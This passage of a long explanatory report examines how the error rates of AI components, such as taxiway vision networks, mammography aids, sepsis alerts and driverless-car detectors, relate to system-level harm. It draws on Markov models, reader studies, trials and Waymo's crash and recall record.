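Badithela and colleagues calculate such a probability from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier reports each possible answer for each true one. They combine the matrix with the car's control software to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. For each state of the car and each possible report from the classifier, they look up what the controller would do and add the probability of that report to the corresponding transition. Standard software can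 then calculate the probability that the car breaks a rule.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to TaxiNet, a neural network for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The researchers sorted these estimates into five positions and three headings and tested them on 11,108 images. The position was right in 62% of the images and the heading in 70%.

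Their published tables and control rules are simple enough to work through two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. TaxiNet recognises that the aircraft is on the line 84.2% of the time, but it mistakes a straight heading for a left one 30.4% of the time. When both happen, the controller turns the aircraft right to correct a deviation that doesn't exist. The probability is 0.842 × 0.304, or 25.6%, and rarer combinations bring the chance of a right turn to 26.6%. All the possibilities for the first step are:

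| Controller's action | Probability | Aircraft's new state |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 61% | On the line, heading straight |
| Turn right | 27% | Right of the line, heading right |
| Turn left | 12% | Left of the line, heading left |

Suppose the aircraft has turned right. At the second step, the controller turns it back 76% of the time and lets it drift further right 20% of the time. In the remaining 3.7% of cases it turns the aircraft right again, which takes the heading past the permitted 35 degrees. This mostly happens when TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is on the line (33.9%) and heading left (10.7%). An aircraft that has turned left almost never makes the equivalent mistake. The probability of exceeding the permitted heading within two steps is therefore

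0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 in 100.

The calculation also shows which mistakes matter most. In 211 of the test images, TaxiNet mistook a right heading for a left one. Correcting them would raise its heading accuracy only from 70% to 72%, but it would reduce the two-step failure probability to roughly 1 in 8,000. Correcting 211 of the 2,139 images in which it mistook a straight heading for a left one would raise accuracy by the same amount, but it would reduce the failure probability by only a tenth. Over more steps, other mistakes would matter more, because the aircraft could also drift off the taxiway.

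Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. About 82% of images pass, and if one fails, the system takes another. Using the tables for images that pass, the same two-step calculation gives about 1 in 230. However, the model gives every new image an independent 82% chance of passing, even though a second photograph of the same badly lit taxiway will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

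### Bright and dark taxiways

The model assumes that the test images are independent and representative, that the mix of conditions never changes, and that errors in position and heading are independent. Watson and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, removed the last assumption by using combined tables for position and heading. They also made separate tables for bright and dark images. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% in bright images and 54% in dark ones.

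They calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line over 40 steps, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight:

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model picks the lighting at random for every step, so conditions can unrealistically switch between bright and dark several times along one taxiway. Its failure probability of 30.7% is far too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones. The failure probability also depends on where the aircraft starts. If the aircraft is likely to start at the far right of the taxiway, the probability in bright conditions rises from 3.0% to 21.5%, even though the table of errors stays the same.

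Watson and colleagues also combine this kind of model with a form of contract. Suppose that an aircraft that starts a stretch of taxiing within certain limits has at most a 1% chance of failing on it, and otherwise ends it within the same limits. Its chance of failing in ten stretches is then at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the same assumptions hold for both bright and dark stretches, this bound applies whatever order they come in, so calculating it doesn't require predicting the weather.

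### Hazards on a motorway

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) models a whole car over thousands of hours. The researchers are from City, University of London and Intel, and two of them worked with Oboril on the motorway error limits. In their model, the car is either driving normally or facing a hazard, such as a slower vehicle close ahead. The car's perception system may detect the hazard, detect it late, miss it or report one that isn't there. Each of these states can lead back to normal driving or to an accident.

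One estimate based on recordings of German motorways is that a hazard appears after about 18 seconds of normal driving and lasts about four seconds, or roughly 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours. If perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000 and the car handles all the others perfectly, the chance of an accident in that time is almost 2%. A human driver with one severe accident per 100,000 hours would have a chance of about 9%. But if the car also mishandles one in a million of the hazards it recognises correctly, the chance of an accident rises above 80%. The car would then be far more dangerous than a human driver, even though perception met a target of one overlooked hazard in 10,000.

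These results depend heavily on numbers that Popov and colleagues assumed rather than measured. The 2% figure assumes that only about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 leads to an accident. If it were one in 100, the chance of an accident would be about 77%, even if every recognised hazard were handled perfectly. False alarms made almost no difference to their results, but they had assumed that at most one in 100,000 causes an accident.

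Their model also assumes that the chance of an accident doesn't depend on how long a hazard has gone unnoticed. Because of this assumption, they found that the delay hardly matters, and they concluded that developers don't need to estimate it precisely. But in the simulations by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, missing just four more frames changed the result from no collisions to a collision every time.

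These models also simplify the environment. Popov and colleagues assume that an automated car meets the same hazards as human drivers, at constant rates. Badithela and colleagues assume that whatever is on the pavement stays there, so their model couldn't represent a woman walking across a road. Researchers could add moving pedestrians, changing weather or the loss of an object's tracking history to such a model, but only if they had thought of these possibilities.

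### Inserting errors on purpose

Developers can discover some interactions without modeling them, by running the real driving software in a simulator and altering what the detector reports. They might delete an object, move it or change its type, then watch what the car does. Czarnecki and Kuwajima inserted runs of missed frames. Switching a crossing pedestrian's reported type every half second would probably have exposed the lost track history in Uber's software, even to a tester who didn't know how the prediction worked.

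*Check Your Blind Spots* describes a similar method that runs while the car is driving. The method places imaginary objects at points on a grid around the car and checks whether any of them would change the planning software's decision. If an object would change it, the car examines that part of the camera image at higher resolution. A point near the car's path may matter at one moment and not the next, because that depends on the car's speed and whether it is already braking.

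Testing one error at a time can miss harmful combinations. If two vehicles ahead each require hard braking, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both removes the reason to brake. A scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs to test, and there are more cases if the tests also vary how long each error lasts and which other errors occur with it. *Check Your Blind Spots* proves that adding imaginary objects one at a time is enough for two simple kinds of planner, including one that brakes according to the single most urgent object. If a planner adds up the effects of several objects, two that seem harmless separately can together change its decision.

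## What changes when a person acts on the component's output?

Engineers can learn how driving software reacts to a missed object by deleting one in a simulator. A person's reaction is harder to predict, because it depends on how busy they are and how often the machine has been wrong before. Yet many safety arguments rely on a person to catch the component's errors. Pai, for example, treats a failed runway-sign alert as a minor failure, which assumes that pilots look for the signs just as carefully with the alert as without it.

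The best evidence comes from medicine, where a clinician usually decides what to do with the output and researchers have compared decisions made with and without it.

### Marked and unmarked cancers

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied breast screening with software that marks suspicious areas on X-ray images (mammograms). A radiologist, or "reader", looks at the images and the marks, then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If she has cancer, the chance that the reader wrongly clears her is

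P(missed) = P(marked) × P(reader misses a marked cancer) + P(unmarked) × P(reader misses an unmarked cancer)

A stand-alone test of the software gives only the probabilities of marked and unmarked. The other two describe the reader. Strigini and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented but realistic numbers:

| Type of cancer | Share of cancers | Software fails to mark it | Reader misses it if marked | Reader misses it if unmarked | Missed overall |
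|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 14.3% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 60.5% |

Suppose the developers in this example can make the software's misses ten times rarer, but only for easy cancers or only for difficult ones. If they choose the easy cancers, the software's overall miss rate falls from 10.4% to 4.7%, but the share of all cancers that readers miss barely changes, from 18.9% to 18.7%. If they choose the difficult ones, the software's miss rate falls only to 6.7%, but the readers' falls to 17.1%. The second improvement helps readers more because they usually find the easy cancers even without the software's mark. Readers would still miss 16.6% of cancers if the software marked every one.

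The gap between 40% and 90% doesn't prove that marks help, though. Some tumours may be hard for both the software and the reader, and marking those might not change the reader's decision. Researchers can separate the two explanations by having readers judge the same cases with and without the software.

Hospitals can also ask readers to study the unmarked images before they look at the software's marks. If readers did this faithfully, they would overlook a suspicious area only when both they and the software missed it. Strigini and colleagues doubt that readers can always keep to this procedure, even if they try.

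### A more sensitive aid and more missed cancers

Now suppose a hospital replaces software that marks 80% of cancers with software that marks 90%. The numbers in this table are invented too:

| | Cancers marked | Reader misses if marked | Reader misses if unmarked | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 80% | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| New software, reader behaves as before | 90% | 10% | 40% | 13% |
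| New software, reader searches less carefully | 90% | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| New software, reader ignores more marks | 90% | 15% | 40% | 17.5% |

In the third row, the reader has come to trust the software and hardly looks at unmarked areas, which is called over-reliance or automation bias. In the fourth, the developers lowered the threshold to increase sensitivity. This also produced many more false marks, so the reader dismisses more of the real ones. This response is called alarm fatigue, and it resembles the delay that Uber added to its automatic braking because of false alarms, except that here a person is responding to them.

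It takes much less alarm fatigue than over-reliance to cancel out the new software's benefit. If alarm fatigue raises readers' miss rate for marked cancers from 10% to 13.3%, the new software is no better than the old. Over-reliance would have to raise their miss rate for unmarked cancers from 40% to 70% to have the same effect.

Readers may also be slow to notice that the software has become more sensitive. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so a radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year sees fewer than 100 cancers. If the software marks 90% of them, it misses fewer than ten. Strigini and colleagues suggest that readers might therefore not change their behaviour. False marks are far more common, so readers are more likely to react to a change in how often they appear.

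Some experimental evidence suggests that better software can make people less careful, although the evidence comes from recruitment. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Big Think reports that recruiters with higher-quality AI did worse than those with lower-quality AI, spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly.

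### Radiologists given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

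| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group did far worse with wrong suggestions. But the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many they would have graded correctly without one. A wrong grade also isn't necessarily a missed cancer. Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that the radiologists' decisions didn't affect any patients.

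In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, typically with 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

If that drop of 32 percentage points also occurred in practice, and the AI marked 90% of cancers, the readers' overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points. They would have to gain at least 3.6 points on the marked cancers to make up for it.

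The experiment may exaggerate the effect. The test set deliberately included many AI errors, and the AI missed 14 of the set's 40 cancers. Readers also correctly cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, 39% instead of 21%. Both changes could occur if readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone. All of them read without AI first, so the order of the rounds might explain part of any such reluctance.

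According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise AI companies to focus on reducing misses, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, because cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read instead of 25. Changing the threshold can't reduce misses without adding marks, so following the advice requires a better model.

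Readers can still benefit on balance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers judged 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better at distinguishing the cancer cases from the others when they had AI support. But averages can hide differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study of 50 readers and 180 mammograms in which an older kind of detection software had no effect on average. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, they report that the software helped the weaker readers and hindered the stronger ones.

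### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on records from the University of Michigan's hospitals.

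Researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC) of Epic's sepsis model, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and the model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes.

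The counts that Wong, Otles and colleagues report say more about the model's usefulness than the AUC does:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| All hospital stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Stays with an alert and sepsis | 843 |
| Stays with an alert, sepsis and no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, but clinicians gave antibiotics in time in most of those cases anyway. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom only 183, about one in 38, had sepsis that clinicians had not treated promptly. To help those 183, staff would have had to take the alerts seriously even though most alerted patients either did not have sepsis or were treated promptly.

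Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84.

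The new version still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of patients with sepsis, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops in the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% varied between health systems, from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different alarm rate. The study wasn't designed to show whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

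### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested a whole screening process that included AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The trial assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

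The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The detection and workload figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
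| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse. It did not show that AI-supported screening prevented interval cancers.

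The rise in sensitivity mostly reflects the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would still have raised sensitivity to 78%.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Doctors might otherwise have found some of the other extra cancers at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many were of each kind.

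### What a stand-alone test leaves out

A stand-alone test could have shown how many recorded cancers the AI gave a score of 10, but not whether radiologists would believe its marks or whether one radiologist with AI would do as well as two without it. Recorded data also give limited information about areas that only the AI flagged, because the women usually had no further tests at the time.

The result depends on the people as well as the software. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes a warning that mammograms in the United States are not routinely read by two radiologists. American hospitals therefore can't assume the same improvement, even with the same AI.

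A model's score can differ greatly from its users' results. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Today's models are much better, but a higher score for the model alone wouldn't show that doctors make better use of it.

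According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), manufacturers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images must also show that it improves radiologists' performance. A trial on patients may be impractically large when a disease is rare, so manufacturers can instead run a reader study, in which radiologists judge recorded images with and without the software. These studies usually include a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening does, which may affect how carefully radiologists look.

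Stand-alone accuracy is more informative when nobody reviews the component's answer. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. It met the FDA's targets in a trial of 900 people, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. With no reader, only the system's own miss rate remains in the formula for missed cases. DiMe, a digital medicine organisation, notes that for devices that assist a reader, stand-alone tests may be enough in certain scenarios but clinical studies are often necessary.

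### Trials are slow and models change

The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. The trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare, with only about 175 among nearly 106,000 women.

Developers had released newer versions of the AI by then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the trial's version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. Hospitals would always be using old software if regulators required a new trial for every version, but if regulators required none, a trial of version 1.7 could be used to justify any later version.

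One response is to test in stages. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers first tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 recorded mammograms from five British screening services, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect the women's care. The second stage showed that the new data differed from the recorded data and that the AI's threshold needed adjusting, before this problem could harm patients. It couldn't show how radiologists would react to the AI's advice, which would take a further stage with a few hospitals or a randomised trial.

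Another response is to monitor the software after release. This is difficult because the software can change the records used to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert can therefore look correct because it prompted a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch to the new version. An alert can also look wrong if it leads to early treatment that prevents the organ damage the definition also requires. Running both versions silently would have avoided these problems, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

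Monitoring can also detect changes in people that a short trial would miss. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared only three months before with three months after, so a change in patients could explain some of the drop. If the doctors' skills did decline, they would be less able to compensate when the AI missed something or stopped working.

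Developers can use Strigini and colleagues' formula to reuse an old trial by keeping the reader's probabilities from the trial, measuring how often the new software marks each type of cancer, and recalculating the result. For version 2.1, most of the measured improvement was in cancers that radiologists had already found, so the formula would probably predict only a small benefit. In a process like MASAI's, a score of 10 also brings in a second radiologist, which could increase the benefit.

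The calculation is valid only while readers respond to the new version as they did to the old one. Sánchez suggests that hospitals track how often clinicians overrule the AI and regularly test how well they perform without it. These checks could reveal a change in behaviour long before there are enough interval cancers to detect it, but researchers have yet to establish how well the checks predict harm.

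## Could testing the whole system replace the link?

The MASAI researchers counted the cancers that the whole screening process missed, so they didn't have to calculate how the AI's marks would change radiologists' decisions. Developers of driverless cars can similarly put the cars on the road and count crashes. They don't have to estimate exposure or assume that errors are independent, and the count includes crashes nobody foresaw. But serious crashes are rare, so measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving.

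### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND calculated how much test driving would be needed to show that self-driving cars are safe. They used the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven and assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time needed |
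|---|---|---|
| The fleet's death rate is no higher than people's, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The fleet's death rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as people's | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The fleet is safer than people, if it really has 20% fewer deaths | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row uses the 3/*n* rule for tests without failures. A single death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles. The last row is so high because a 20% improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. If the cars' true death rate were 80% lower, they would have an 87% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles, which allows up to two deaths.

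Aviation's strictest targets are much harder to confirm by testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can establish by testing that life-critical software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Even if no failures occurred, the test would take three billion hours, or 34 years on 10,000 machines. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separate versions of the software, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as long.

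Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is then

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has only an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one. Anyone who tests a system for a thousand hours and wants to claim it will run for a billion without failing must get nearly all of their confidence from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could be strong enough.

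Testing the whole system can work for milder targets. The warning system in Pai's runway example is allowed one failure per 1,000 flight hours, so 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would be enough.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, 275 million driverless miles seemed absurd. Waymo had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same places, whoever was at fault:

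| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals here use an exact Poisson calculation and treat the human rate as known, so they account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the comparison with human drivers.

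One way to get the comparison wrong is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for the fleet. American drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but since most crashes involve more than one vehicle, the rate of crashed vehicles is 3.3 per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own vehicles, so 3.3 is the right benchmark. If 1.9 were used instead, a fleet that drove exactly as well as people would look nearly twice as dangerous.

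People also leave many crashes unreported. A national estimate found that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, and Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, but it is based on only three crashes. Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get a police report in time. If two such crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

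The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and kept only 22% of the 736 they considered from all companies. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than people and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The comparison included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes, so the 68% could plausibly be anything from 59% to 75%. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because the others don't publish their driverless mileage.

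It would be hard to explain away a reduction this large in injury crashes. Deaths are still unresolved. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.09, one would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a perfect record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's first threshold. (A proper comparison would use the rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on the same streets.)

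Counting crashes regardless of fault also makes a small number of deaths hard to interpret. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas isn't in the comparison yet, but if it were, that death could count against Waymo, even though a human driver in the same place might have done no better.

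Waymo may pass 580 million miles in a little over a year, assuming it drives five million miles a week. But the result would be an average over many software versions and many kinds of street.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a new software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it move.

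Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first case on 22 September. By mid-November, its cars had received 12 citations for this behaviour, and a fix had reached all 3,067 affected vehicles. None of the incidents ended in a collision, so none appears in the crash statistics. If one car had seriously injured a child, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and the reduction would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

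A test of the detector wouldn't have exposed the problem either. The cars had seen the buses, which is why they were stopping.

The fix may not have been enough. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency hasn't yet determined why. In at least one case after the fix, a human remote assistant made the mistake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes how a car in Austin stopped for a bus in January 2026 and sent the assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

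Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says the company's cars do better than human drivers around school buses and points out that people in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. That may be right, but a comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

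The statistics also don't measure safety on roads they don't cover. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too little on them. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar incidents, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the November incidents came after corrective action. The construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

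### Before release and after each update

Crash statistics come too late for the decision to release a car, because they accumulate only once the car is sharing the road with the public. Waymo instead uses its safety framework and safety case to judge whether a release is safe enough, and later checks both against the crash record.

At the assumed five million miles a week, each new release would need about three weeks without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers on serious crashes, and 55 weeks without a death to show the same for deaths. The release that caused the school bus problem was in wide use for about two months. Waymo mostly pools the miles of all releases, which gives narrower intervals, but the average then mainly reflects software that the cars no longer run.

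Component tests take only hours, so developers can repeat them for every version. But these tests can mislead, as the school bus case shows. A new prediction method could score better than the old one on recorded traffic and still trigger a feature that had been harmless until then. Developers would have had to run the complete software past a simulated bus to discover the problem.

There may be no crash record for rare conditions. It hardly ever snows in the five areas in Waymo's comparison, so the 271 million miles driven there provide almost no evidence about driving on snow. Developers can at least test the detector on recordings from colder places and the brakes on an icy track before sending cars to those places.

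Crash counts are also weak evidence about causes. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. The 88 front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers may be hitting Waymo's cars while those cars wait at lights, as happens with any car, or Waymo's cars may be braking for things that aren't there. Finding out requires logs of what each car detected before the crash and why it braked.

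### Cars without a detector

End-to-end driving models, which plan a path directly from camera images, have no separate detector to test. A vision-language-action model also accepts instructions in ordinary language and can explain what it is doing.

One response is to divide the safety case by stages of development instead of parts of the car. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) does this for end-to-end cars. The team comes from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British company that develops such cars. The paper splits the argument into three stages (requirements, testing, and monitoring after release), each stage into steps, and each step into six factors borrowed from factory quality control. These factors include people, methods and materials, and a training dataset counts as a material.

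This works for any design and could reveal, for example, that nobody had checked the test data. But the first step in the argument replaces "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements", and adds a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. That side claim contains the difficult part of the link, which is getting from harm on the road to a requirement.

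In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) start from what the car is supposed to do. Their example is SimLingo, a research model that takes instructions and drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator. They list five functions, including processing the camera image properly, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. They then consider what would happen if a function failed in each of nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing.

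The results fill in two reusable argument patterns. The first is used to argue, situation by situation, that the model rejects dangerous instructions. A model that refused every instruction would satisfy that pattern but make no progress, so the second is used to argue that the model accepts safe ones. Because standard hazard analysis considers only what can go wrong, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues had to extend it with "safe events" to get the second pattern.

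No step depends on a detector's miss rate, but a link is still needed. To derive a crash rate from these patterns, developers would need to know how often passengers give dangerous instructions, how often the model obeys them, and how often obeying ends in a crash. Those are the three factors in ISCaP, with a bad instruction in place of a missed object. The published argument doesn't include that calculation, and its top claim applies only inside the simulator. It still needs evidence that the model processes the camera image properly. The patterns don't yet cover conflicts between what the model perceives through different channels, which the researchers leave to later work.

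Developers can look for that evidence in intermediate outputs. Many end-to-end models produce a list of detected objects alongside the planned path, and SimLingo can generate written comments on the scene. But the part of the network that plans the path may not use these outputs, so measuring their miss rate, as one would for a detector, may not show how often the planner misses an object. For example, a model could write "stopping for a pedestrian" when it is braking because the car ahead has braked. It could also stop for a pedestrian it failed to mention.

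The model's comments can still be useful as warning signs. Suppose a model approaches 1,000 simulated pedestrians, and fails to brake for five of the 950 it mentions and five of the 50 it doesn't. Its failure rate is about 0.5% when it mentions the pedestrian and 10% when it doesn't. This difference is worth knowing even if the comments have no influence on the brakes. To find out whether the model is reacting to the pedestrian, developers could remove her from the images, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the car still stops.

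A linking argument for such a car can also start from whole encounters instead of frames. Developers can measure the share of simulated encounters that the model handles wrongly and multiply it by how often such encounters occur on the road. They still need evidence that the model behaves on the road as it does in the simulator.

### Checking the assumptions on the road

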